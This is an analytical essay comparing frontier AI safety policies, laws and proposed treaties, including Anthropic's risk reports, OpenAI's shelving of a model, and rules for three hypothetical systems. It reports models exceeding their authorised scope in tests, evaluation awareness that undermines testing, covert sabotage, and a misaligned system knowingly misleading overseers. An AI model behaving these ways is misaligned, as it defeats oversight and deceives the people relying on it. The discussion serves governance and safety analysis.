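Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its scaling policy, decide whether the report is adequate and what the company may then train or release. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Both must approve the report if the decision depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other developers' models.

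Outside review is compulsory only when a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has cut information from the public report that readers would need to judge the risk. The Trust can also request a review, but had not done so for the August 2026 report when thezvi discussed it in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR still reviewed the misalignment section. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it cut nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions. METR (2026) had also received non-public material for an earlier review of the February report's section on automated research.

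If the argument for safety is too weak, the policy commits Anthropic to delay in two situations:

- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

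Both commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the automated-research threshold. The policy also doesn't cover what may be the most likely case, in which Anthropic and a careless rival both have highly capable models. Anthropic would then be neither clearly ahead nor surrounded by careful competitors, so the policy would not require it to wait.

Before February 2026, Anthropic had promised not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if careful companies paused alone, careless ones would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that "this situation has not yet arisen". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi complains that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

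The argument about competitors has some force, but any company could make it, and if each waits for the others to become careful, all of them may proceed without a good safety argument. Anthropic answers that third parties should decide, preferably for the whole industry, which developers must make a safety argument and whether it is good enough. That would bring its recommendations for the industry closer to Aguirre's licensing than to its own plan as a company.

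Anthropic can still pause when no rule requires it to. On 30 November 2026 it suspended the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the six-week delay proactive and said that no particular safety risk had prompted it, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model for research on future ones. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news.

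The roadmap of safety goals that Anthropic publishes alongside the policy is also voluntary. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that these are "no hard commitments", although Anthropic accepts that missing them would reflect poorly on it. Some are at least easy to check. For example, Anthropic aimed to build, by January 2027, a method for finding ways around its weapons filters that matched everything its bug bounty participants could find. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as met in October 2026, after a comparison with bounties run from April to September.

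### The argument that Anthropic's models are safe enough

The debate-based sketch by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues showed what an alignment argument might look like for a future system. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August contains one for models that already existed, chiefly Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. It has eight main claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities that would let them do harm unnoticed.
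2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about has low expected harm.
3. Severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive, so that it affects the model's behaviour in general, is very unlikely.
4. Severe misalignment that is unknown and appears only in particular contexts has low expected harm.
5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment.
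7. Anthropic has considered the ways that harm could happen thoroughly enough.
8. The risk that somebody deliberately engineered misalignment into a model is low.

The argument sorts misalignment by whether Anthropic has found it and how widely it appears. For each kind, Anthropic argues that it is rare or does little harm, and that safeguards would probably contain the worst of it. The argument combines alignment arguments with control arguments (claims 5 and 6) and a limited inability argument (claim 1).

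The third claim has to be very strong because the sixth is weak. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 2% chance of unknown pervasive misalignment and a 60% chance that safeguards would prevent the resulting catastrophe. The remaining risk could be as high as 0.8% (0.02 × 0.4), eight times the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues gave as an example of an acceptable risk. To reach 0.1% with the same safeguards, Anthropic would have to show that the chance of such misalignment was at most 0.25%.

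Anthropic offers four reasons for the third claim:

- Experience with its earlier models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
- Experience with training processes that were adversarially designed suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The particular training that these models received is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- The alignment assessment of the finished models makes it unlikely.

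Each of these alone supports at most "unlikely". Anthropic needs them together to reach "very unlikely", which works only if they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. Evaluation awareness could make several fail at once. If a model can tell when it is being tested, its good behaviour in the alignment assessment proves little, and the good record of earlier models is also weaker evidence to the extent that it comes from similar tests.

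Anthropic acknowledges four limitations of its argument. Evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. The models' covert capabilities may be stronger than it thinks, which would undermine claim 1. Context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected, which would undermine claim 4. Finally, capabilities or tendencies might change suddenly with scale, making experience with earlier models a poor guide. Critics of the whole approach worry about this last possibility, a failure of continuity.

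Nobody can yet fully support the steps that depend on observing a model that may know it is being observed. The first claim in the debate-based sketch has much the same gap. More tests of the same kind would help only if the model could not recognise them as tests. The August report also includes a review of the argument by Claude, Anthropic's own AI. The review may catch mistakes, but it is weak evidence about whether Claude is honest.

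METR's reviewers questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low, according to a heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Someone could accept both judgements by believing that the models of mid-2026 are fairly safe, for instance because they aren't good enough at hiding, but that the argument would not apply to a much more capable model.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found that Anthropic had left its bioweapon filters off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. Anthropic's policy promises to maintain such filters, among other protections. The policy also requires the company to disclose noteworthy departures from its stated practice, which it did in this case. But a safety argument that assumes certain safeguards depends on the company's ability to keep them switched on.

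### OpenAI and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI manages severe risks through its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) says goes beyond current legal requirements in places. The framework grades dangerous capabilities, with "Critical" above "High". In August 2026, OpenAI announced it was rewriting its safety rules after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during an internal cybersecurity test. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI also tightened its research systems and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success.

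On 1 September the company named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level in the framework. This did not stop the company from starting to release the model two days later, but it did limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

At the end of September OpenAI shelved the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters, following the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, and the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

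This is the clearest case so far of a developer holding back a model because of how it behaved rather than what it could do. Nobody doubted that the model was capable, so the developer could not have argued that it was safe because it was unable to cause harm. The case shows that alignment tests can block a commercial release even during intense competition.

OpenAI's decision to cancel the public release is weaker as a precedent for a safety requirement. OpenAI ran the tests after it had trained the model, and it made the decision itself. Outsiders had no agreed pass mark to check the result against, and OpenAI could change its mind without any authority's consent. Cancelling a public release also doesn't address sabotage inside the company, where Anthropic thinks the danger from misalignment will appear first.

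David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned that autumn. He wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" in a statement quoted at length in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Robinson thinks better rules and laws will not be enough unless the companies' culture also changes. Outsiders can't learn much about that culture from a written framework.

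### How much do the written policies commit companies to?

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the policies of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, how it reduces them and who is responsible. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, they gave a score, quoted the relevant text and explained their reasoning.

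Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the best practice among its competitors on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Part of the policy | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance of risk | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risk | 16% | 47% |
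| Analysing and evaluating risk | 17% | 39% |

Even the best practices combined score only 39% on analysing risk, the lowest combined score for any area. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. For loss of control, which includes dangers from misaligned AI, companies mostly described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would apply. These are the parts of a requirement that an alignment-first plan needs most.

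Other industries have already worked out how to do governance, yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, and did not make clear who could veto a decision.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scores have limits. The scores measure whether a document contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. Scoring involves judgement, and the framework comes from Campos and colleagues (2025), whose lead author also worked on this paper. Low scores may also be normal in a young field. The scores predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, which added regular Risk Reports but removed the unconditional pledge, so the 34% may now be too high or too low.

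However, one of their warnings applies well to the new policy. They noted that several companies measured their own risk relative to competitors, which could let standards weaken across the industry. Anthropic's rewrite moved the company further toward measuring risk this way.

### What the law requires

Most of these requirements are voluntary. Anthropic calls its policy a "voluntary framework", and the self-policing accord that several AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 is not legally enforceable. The European Union and California impose some legal duties, but neither requires a company to prove that its AI is aligned.

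The EU AI Act creates obligations for companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A company can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria. California's SB 53, also called the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish their frameworks, including how they manage risks from models used only inside the company. A developer that violates its own framework faces fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

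Under the California approach, a company breaks the law by violating its own framework, so a company that promises less has less to violate. Stelling and colleagues also find it legally unclear what would count as a violation. The $1 million fine isn't much of a deterrent either. It is less than a millionth of Anthropic's value soon after its shares began trading in November 2026, which was about $1.3 trillion.

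Both Anthropic and OpenAI keep separate documents for legal compliance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers released models and, "in some cases", models used internally, where the risk is that a model circumvents oversight. Nathan Calvin, a critic whose exchange with Amodei appears in thezvi's post, describes Anthropic's equivalent as weaker than its main policy, with nothing binding on internal use. If he is right, the promises most relevant to sabotage are mainly ones that no regulator enforces.

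OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want stricter law. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national rules based on capability. In November, Anthropic's Amodei asked for risk assessments that cover internal models, compulsory testing by government agencies or third parties, and measures to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. But a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would also have overridden much state law, according to thezvi, who was not sure the bill would be better than passing nothing.

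### A standard for superintelligence

These plans have no standard specific to superintelligence. Shah and colleagues set aside its novel risks, and Anthropic's highest threshold is for automated research. A system far beyond that level would face the same broad requirement of a strong argument that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Amodei thinks AI can be built safely and that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, but he adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He does not say what evidence would change his mind.

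A developer could reasonably reply that detailed tests make no sense for a system nobody understands yet. Anthropic gives a similar reason for dropping fixed lists of safeguards for future models, saying the lists were too rigid. Waiting is a good policy if there will be time to write the tests later, but there may not be. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that automated research will start a runaway feedback loop, leaving people very little time to notice problems and react.

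Anthropic's reporting schedule illustrates the difficulty. If progress doubled in pace, as in the company's own example, six months would bring the ninefold gain that previously took a year. A Risk Report could therefore be behind by what used to be a year's progress when the next one appeared. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. This would help if the company recognised the change promptly.

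Shah and colleagues expect that AI systems may have to take on more of the safety work for it to keep up. At the same stage, Anthropic wants analysts to consider whether AI has tampered with the evidence. People would then be setting the standard for superintelligence with help from systems whose alignment was still uncertain. Anthropic told investors that it does not currently expect to be able to use Claude safely to design its successors without meaningful human oversight, and that it may change its policy to keep people in control of that process.

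## Do avoidance plans ask less of the same system?

Avoidance plans mostly deal with weaker AI than alignment-first plans do, so they could look lenient without being so. A fairer test is to apply both kinds of plan to the same AI. Take three invented systems:

- System A is an agent with expert-level skill in most fields. It works for hours without supervision and writes code for AI research. Training took 5×10²⁶ FLOP.
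- System B is just as broad and skilled, but it only answers questions. Training took 5×10²⁵ FLOP.
- System C designs proteins and does nothing else. Training took 5×10²³ FLOP.

Anthropic's scaling policy stands in for the alignment-first plans because its thresholds are more specific than Google DeepMind's. None of the plans was written with these three systems in mind, so some entries in the table are interpretations. These entries include "probably" or "possibly" where the plan leaves the answer open.

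| System | Aguirre | ControlAI | Scher and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: research agent | RT-3: approved plan before training; before deployment, a safety case that includes alignment | Training licence; possibly illegal because it improves AI | Ban on training a new one; an existing one may keep running | Probably a report on capabilities, behaviour, monitoring and risk; possibly the rules for automated research |
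| B: question-answerer | Probably RT-2: registration; before deployment, a safety case, audits and approval | Training licence and a safety case | Ban on training a new one; an existing one may keep running | Probably filters, access controls and security against weapons misuse |
| C: protein designer | RT-1: nothing before training; possibly a safety case before deployment | No training licence; probably a safety case | Inspectors' written approval and whitelisted methods, possibly with a presumption of approval | Probably nothing, unless it gives real help with weapons |

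### The research agent

System A has all three of Aguirre's properties in a strong form, which puts it in RT-3. Its developer must therefore show that it is aligned with human values and that people can control it and switch it off. Anthropic's policy is less demanding on alignment, because an argument that A will not carry out sabotage can rest partly on restricting and monitoring its work. RT-3 lists controllability and alignment separately, so good controls would not excuse a developer from showing alignment. The most explicit alignment requirement in the table therefore comes from an avoidance plan.

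A could also break Aguirre's cap on running speed. The cap of 10²⁰ FLOP per second equals the speed of about 100,000 H100 chips, far more than one copy of A is likely to need. However, his accounting rules in *Keep the Future Human* include all the computation that feeds into an output, even from other neural networks. If each copy of A used eight H100s, about 12,500 copies would reach the cap if they worked on one problem and read each other's results, but apparently not if they worked separately for different customers.

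Under ControlAI's brief, A needs a training licence and is then subject to the ban on AI improving AI. The exemption for hand-written software in the earlier *A Narrow Path* wouldn't apply, since developers find both A and the models it works on through optimisation. The brief is unclear about what the ban covers, because it introduces its prohibitions as rules on "high-risk AI behaviours" and then calls them "prohibited capabilities". If the ban covers behaviours, a company could build A and use it for accounting. If it covers capabilities, A is illegal even if it never does AI research, and so is any other model that can write good machine-learning code.

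The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would treat A differently depending on whether its training finished before the treaty took effect. Training A afterwards would be banned because it takes 500 times the treaty's limit on computation, and the developer would have no opportunity to make a safety case. Article II adds a legal presumption that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence. If A already existed, its owner could keep running it in a monitored facility without showing that it was aligned, and could even train it further, up to 10²³ FLOP per run, or 0.02% of the original computation.

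Scher and colleagues could fairly reply that they did not design the treaty for a world where A already exists. They say governments would then have to control the use of AI as well as its training, because a system like A could discover more efficient algorithms that make up for the limits on hardware. Their draft has no such controls. Article VIII would still forbid A's owner from using it for banned research, but they admit that inspectors would find this much harder to verify than a ban on training. The lack of controls on use becomes a more serious problem the longer governments wait to sign.

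Some alignment-first developers want to use a system like A to automate alignment research itself. Scher and colleagues argue that this would be an irresponsible gamble. The first systems able to do the work may not solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones are more dangerous to create. The plan also requires either that A is already aligned or that people can get useful work out of a misaligned A. They think each of these is unlikely on its face, and they doubt that anyone could become justifiably confident of either. Shah and colleagues are more hopeful because they expect AI systems to take on part of the safety work if progress accelerates. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether anyone could have good enough evidence about A to rely on what it produces.

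### The question-answerer

System B seems to belong in RT-2, because it is general and intelligent but has little autonomy. However, Aguirre counts a system as strongly autonomous if someone could easily make it perform many-step tasks. Programmers can turn a model that answers questions into an agent by writing software that carries out the steps the model suggests, returns the results and prompts it for the next step. Aguirre lists GPT-4 as lacking strong autonomy, presumably because such software did not achieve much with it. The same software might work well with an expert-level model. B would then belong in RT-3, and its developer would have to show alignment for a product that only answers questions.

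His liability rules might be lenient on the same model. One safe harbour covers models below a compute threshold that regulators would set at least ten times lower than the caps, which means at most 10²⁶ FLOP for training. If they set it near that maximum, B would qualify, provided it also ran slowly enough. Its developer could then escape strict liability but still face the alignment requirement of RT-3. A is too large for this exemption.

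ControlAI deals with B's conversion into an agent at a later stage. B's developer needs a training licence, and anyone who builds an agent on top of it needs an application licence. Approval would probably not be automatic, because the agent adds capabilities. This seems better than Aguirre's arrangement, as long as the regulator can find whoever converts B. If the developer publishes B's weights, anyone with suitable chips could convert it in private.

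Alignment still matters for B, even though B cannot act. In Shah and colleagues' example, a misaligned system knowingly gives its overseers a wrong answer, which requires only the ability to answer questions. If thousands of engineers relied on B, slightly bad advice about security could do a lot of harm. Shah and colleagues would both train such a model to be aligned and monitor it. Anthropic's policy would require an argument about sabotage only if B's advice could plausibly make a global catastrophe much more likely, and that is harder to judge for an adviser than for an agent.

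The treaty's limits are the same for A and B. B exceeds the training limit 50 times over, so the treaty bans it too.

### The protein designer

System C is the only one of the three that Scher and colleagues would normally let a developer train from scratch, and their plan requires far more of that developer than the other plans do. C falls in the band where an American and a Chinese inspector must both approve every training run in writing. The technical body can create a presumption of approval for medical technology, and this might cover protein design. But the draft doesn't specify whether the presumption would bind the inspectors, either of whom can refuse.

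MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the treaty confirms that research on narrow scientific applications stays legal. A biologist could therefore research protein design freely but would still need two governments' signatures to train a model as large as C.

After training, the technical body may test C. Scher and colleagues suggest the body could look for dangerous capabilities in particular fields, unexpected behaviour, and training data that would prepare a model for dangerous tasks. These tests are the closest the treaty comes to an examination of the system itself instead of its training run. The draft doesn't make C's release depend on the results.

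Aguirre would put C in RT-1 with AlphaFold and require nothing before training. He might move it to a higher tier if it could design toxins, as he would with an expert virology system. ControlAI would not require a training licence either, though C's developer would probably need to use a licensed data centre. Training C at 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the licensing threshold for data centres, would take 58 days, and most companies would want to finish sooner. The prohibition on systems without a robust safety case also applies to C. The main concern with a protein designer is probably that it could help somebody make a biological weapon, so the safety case would mostly be about users.

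Shah and colleagues use a definition of AGI that requires skill across a wide range of tasks, which excludes C. They note that AlphaFold's understanding of proteins far exceeds any human's. C gets light treatment because it is narrow, even though it may be superhuman at its one task. None of the four plans would require anyone to show that C is aligned.

### Which plan asks less on each part?

For the three systems, avoidance plans mostly ask more than alignment-first plans about outside approval, timing and what happens when evidence is missing. With one large exception, they also ask at least as much about what a system would do if it could cause harm.

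| Part of the requirement | Who asks less? |
|---|---|
| Property to be shown | Anthropic asks less than Aguirre for A; Scher and colleagues ask least for systems that already exist |
| Risk tolerated | Nobody can say, because no plan gives a figure |
| Strength of evidence | Anthropic asks less than Aguirre; Scher and colleagues require little evidence about behaviour |
| Who judges | Anthropic |
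| When | Anthropic before training; possibly Aguirre for use inside the company |
| What happens on failure | Anthropic, except for systems that already exist |

The exception on what must be shown is an existing A or B system under the treaty. Aguirre requires alignment for A, and ControlAI wants robust arguments that a system "won't use" its dangerous capabilities. Scher and colleagues require neither, though an alignment-first developer might not need a formal alignment argument for B either. Omitting the requirement matters little for new systems, because the compute limit already rules out A and B, but it lets an existing capable system stay in use without anyone having to show what it would do.

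Aguirre gives two standards for acceptable risk but no number for either. To deploy B, a developer must show that the risk of major harm is below "authorized levels". To escape strict liability on grounds of safety, the developer needs a proof that the system is safe or an analysis showing a "negligible" level of expected harm. Anthropic uses words like "unlikely" instead of a number. Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and note that the nuclear industry guards against risks hundreds of times less likely. That doesn't help much with B, because a developer who estimated the risk at 1% could agree with them and carry on. The plans do differ in who would choose the missing number. Under Aguirre's plan it would be a public authority, and under Anthropic's it would be the company itself.

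Aguirre also wants stronger evidence. For B he requires independent audits with black-box and white-box red-teaming, in which testers attack the model first as ordinary users and then with access to its internal workings. Anthropic's policy requires outside review only in a narrow set of cases. The treaty's inspectors would see more of C's training than most auditors see of a model's, but they would mainly be checking for unapproved techniques, which could tell them little about how C behaves even if their evidence were complete.

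The plans differ most in who judges whether a system is safe. Under Aguirre's plan, a developer that wanted to sell B in 30 countries would need approval from the authorities in all 30. The treaty requires a developer of C to satisfy inspectors from a rival power. At Anthropic, two of the company's own officers decide.

Anthropic needs no outside permission before training any of the three systems. Aguirre requires advance approval for A but only registration for B, so he is much less strict about timing than ControlAI or Scher and colleagues. His plan may also have a gap after training. The table in his appendix sets requirements for "deployment" without saying whether that includes use by the company's own researchers. If it doesn't, the company could use A to develop its successor with only the plan that the authority approved before training. Anthropic's policy does cover internal models.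 Aguirre would probably want internal use to count, given how strongly he warns against building systems first and judging them later. He needs to say so, because the most dangerous uses of A may come before the company offers it to customers.

When the evidence isn't good enough, Aguirre would keep the system out of use. Scher and colleagues would have the owner of a cluster switch it off if inspectors could not verify what it was doing. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a stronger mechanism in some proposals, where countries hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. Under all these rules, doubt or disagreement stops the work. Anthropic's policy requires a delay in response to a weak safety argument only in the two situations it specifies. Scher and colleagues' treaty reverses its own default for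 training runs below 10²² FLOP and for existing models, so the owner of an existing model can keep running it until someone else finds a reason to object.

### Comparing plans, systems and practice

Scher and colleagues compare the two approaches as whole plans. They list strict government licensing as a rival to their treaty and reject it because nobody, "including regulators or an international standards body", knows how to align advanced AI. They class Aguirre's proposal with their own, but the objection seems to apply to his RT-3 as well. If no regulator can tell whether A is aligned, then either no honest regulator will approve it, or regulators will approve systems on evidence that doesn't show they are aligned. In the first case, the conditional requirement amounts to a ban. Aguirre might not mind, since he hopes his liability rules will have much the same effect.

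*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, written by an Anthropic employee in a personal capacity, by contrast treats restraint on capabilities as one of three factors in developing AI safely, alongside progress on safety and the evaluation of risk. Safety work takes time, and developers may not have enough of it at each stage unless someone slows development. On this view, a developer of A might need both a delay and a safety case, and would use the delay to produce the evidence. ControlAI's licences and Aguirre's tiers already combine the two to some extent.

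Requiring less of permitted AI than of superintelligence doesn't show that a plan has lower standards, because the systems differ. Scher and colleagues ask nothing about C's alignment, but before the halt ends they want an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work. An alignment-first developer would also ask less of C than of a superintelligence. Much does depend on the conditions for ending a halt, though. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, most proposed limits are meant to end eventually, because broad restrictions would give up some of AI's benefits. If governments chose easy conditions, an avoidance plan could let developers build superintelligence on weaker evidence than a careful alignment-first developer would accept.

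It is also a mistake to compare one side's proposals with the other side's conduct. None of the three avoidance plans is in force, so nobody knows how well regulators would apply them. AI companies do have a record, and they have sometimes been stricter than their written policies and sometimes laxer. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra although no outside authority required it to, while Anthropic omitted some of the bioweapon filters it promised in its policy.

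A treaty would have failures too, but its bans on A and B would be much easier to enforce than its approval rule for C, at least while training methods stayed as they were in 2025. Scher and colleagues think inspectors might find it quite difficult to locate clusters of fewer than 100 H100s. On their assumptions about chip performance, 100 H100s could train C in about 58 days, but would need 16 years for B and 160 years for A.

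The treaty's strict rules would also take effect late, because MIRI expects countries to adopt the agreement in stages. In the path it describes, the United States and China first track chips and promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure. They then start notifying each other of major training runs, and later negotiate binding limits. Until those limits took effect, a company could train a new A under the agreement as long as its government gave notice, and Anthropic's voluntary policy would require more of the developer than the treaty would.

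## Why might weaker AI justify a lower requirement?

Both camps already match their requirements to the danger. Shah and colleagues leave ordinary AI mistakes, such as burning out a transmission line, to testing and other standard engineering. These practices have made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and Shah and colleagues expect them to work about as well for AI. They reserve special methods for severe risks, because developers can't wait for severe harm to happen before deciding how to prevent it. Supporters of an avoidance plan can apply the same reasoning to whole systems and argue that, if nobody builds superintelligence, the remaining AI needs rules closer to those for cars or medicines.

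### Survivable harm and second chances

Scher and colleagues accept that increasingly capable AI tools could cause unprecedented catastrophes. Rapid automation might destabilise economies, new military capabilities might tempt states to strike first, and criminals might develop biological weapons. But they think "humanity can probably survive them". They consider extinction plausible once AI systems stop being passive tools and are capable enough to disempower people permanently.

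Survival is a weak safety standard, since humanity would also survive a pandemic that killed 400 million people. The argument supports a lower requirement for tools than for superintelligence, but it doesn't show that the requirement for tools should be low.

Aguirre is also cautious. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he compares a tool to a chainsaw and a system that is unsafe by nature to a pet tiger. On whether society can manage powerful tools, he first answers "a clear...maybe". He later considers them "probably manageable", provided that people have the will to coordinate and the tools stay comparable to the most advanced systems of early 2025. He also wants strong restrictions on publishing powerful models, laws against AI that impersonates people, and probably some form of universal income or assets. These measures would require more work from the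 rest of society, even if a tool's developer faced a lower requirement.

The second argument is that if a weaker AI failed, people would still be around to fix the fault and try again. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that engineers normally learn from failures but couldn't do so with superintelligence. Researchers can test an alignment method only on systems too weak to overpower them, and the method must then work the first time on a system that could overpower them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't repair after launch.

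But people have to notice a failure before they can correct it, and it may do great harm first. In *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Gilman recounts a conversation with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook. Russell told him that the head of one AI company doubted governments would act before a "Chernobyl-scale disaster", and considered such a disaster the best case because the alternative was something larger and irreversible. Russell's examples were a cyberattack that takes down a national power grid and an engineered pathogen. He put the deaths from Chernobyl at about 4,000 and from COVID at 20 million, so a failure that humanity can recover from may still kill thousands or millions of people.

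### Checking the work and keeping the benefits

A developer needs less evidence about what a system is inclined to do if someone can check what it has done. For example, an experienced programmer can read a few hundred lines of code from an assistant and find the bug. This is a reason to require less evidence of alignment while people can keep up with a system's abilities and, as Shah and colleagues add, its speed. It applies only if people check the work instead of approving it automatically.

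Aguirre would keep people closely involved in what a tool does and build larger systems from parts that people can monitor. He described the language models of early 2025 as being in "something of a sweet spot", smart enough to understand what people want but not to plan elaborate deceptions or cause huge harm when they got it wrong. The argument would weaken if later permitted systems became capable of such deception or harm.

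The last argument is that a demanding alignment standard would deprive people of AI's benefits. Nobody can yet make a strong alignment argument of the kind that Buhl, Pfau and colleagues sketched, so a regulator who required one from every medical or scientific system would block most of them. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If the rule delayed enough treatments to raise that number by 0.2%, another 120,000 people would die each year.

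Aguirre thinks narrower systems can deliver most of what people want from AI. AlphaFold, for example, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thinks models of GPT-4's size could power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth". Aguirre admits that curing all diseases would take longer without AGI and calls this "a real cost".

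Alignment-first developers can use the same argument against Aguirre, because a ban on superintelligence delays the cures it would have produced. Aguirre replies that waiting is a much safer mistake, since humanity can build AGI later and almost everyone will still benefit. But people who are already ill may not live long enough to benefit.

### An illustration with invented numbers

A rough calculation shows how these arguments fit together. Suppose that an avoidance plan is in force. The expected number of deaths from AI each year is then about

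pH + qrD

- p is the chance in a given year of a serious but ordinary failure of permitted AI, and H is the number of people it kills.
- q is the chance in a given year that the limit fails, either because someone secretly builds a far more capable system or because regulators misclassify one as permitted.
- r is the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone if the limit has failed.
- D is the world's population, about 8×10⁹.

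All the inputs except D are invented. Let p be 1% and H be 10,000, so that ordinary failures cause 100 expected deaths a year. Let q be one in 10,000 and r be one in ten. The yearly chance of catastrophe is then one in 100,000, which gives 80,000 expected deaths a year.

| Change to the inputs | Expected deaths avoided each year |
|---|---|
| Cut p a hundredfold, to 0.01% | 99 |
| Halve q | 40,000 |
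| Cut r tenfold, to 1% | 72,000 |

With these inputs, even a hundredfold improvement in ordinary systems' behavior reduces risk far less than a modest improvement in the limit. The two kinds of risk would be equal only if q fell to about one in eight million. Therefore, a regulator who relaxes conduct rules because permitted AI is weak needs strong evidence that it is weak and will stay weak.

Alignment affects the calculation mainly through r. A very capable system that regulators had misclassified would be less likely to cause a catastrophe if its developer had aligned it. Requiring alignment for permitted AI is therefore partly a safeguard in case the limit fails. It would help only if the alignment held in a system much stronger than anyone thought they were building, and Scher and colleagues expect current methods to fail in such systems.

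The result depends heavily on H. If an ordinary failure killed as many people as COVID, the first term would rise from 100 to 200,000, more than double the second. Cutting p a hundredfold would then save 198,000 lives a year. The case for a lower requirement is therefore weak for any system that could help start a pandemic, even one far from superintelligence.

For superintelligence to match the original total of 80,100 deaths, its yearly risk of catastrophe would have to be about one in 100,000. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a worked example from the AI Futures Project in which the chance of catastrophe is far higher, at 75% over an 18-month takeoff at full speed. It falls to about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. These figures are judgements too, and they cover a whole takeoff instead of a year. Someone who believed a developer could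 reduce the risk to one in a million a year should prefer superintelligence to the avoidance plan in this illustration, even before counting the benefits of superintelligence.

The risk also depends on time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats the risk of catastrophe as cumulative, so a 1% chance each month becomes about 11% over a year. It separates the danger of each month spent at a given level of capability from the danger of each further gain. A halt avoids most of the danger from further gains, but the monthly danger keeps accumulating. Over the 20 years that ControlAI wants, the invented inputs give a 0.02% chance of catastrophe. If q were one in 100 instead of one in 10,000, the chance would be 2%, or 160 million expected deaths.

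Multiplying even a small probability by the whole population gives a large number. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, notes that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save over eight million lives in expectation. Almost any q an analyst chooses will dominate the total, and nobody can measure a q of one in 10,000. The calculation can show which evidence matters most, but it can't replace that evidence.

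### Numerical limits in other industries

Regulators elsewhere do put numbers on acceptable risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, collected several examples:

| Regulated risk | Limit |
|---|---|
| US aircraft: a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear plants: death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year; broadly acceptable below 10⁻⁶ |
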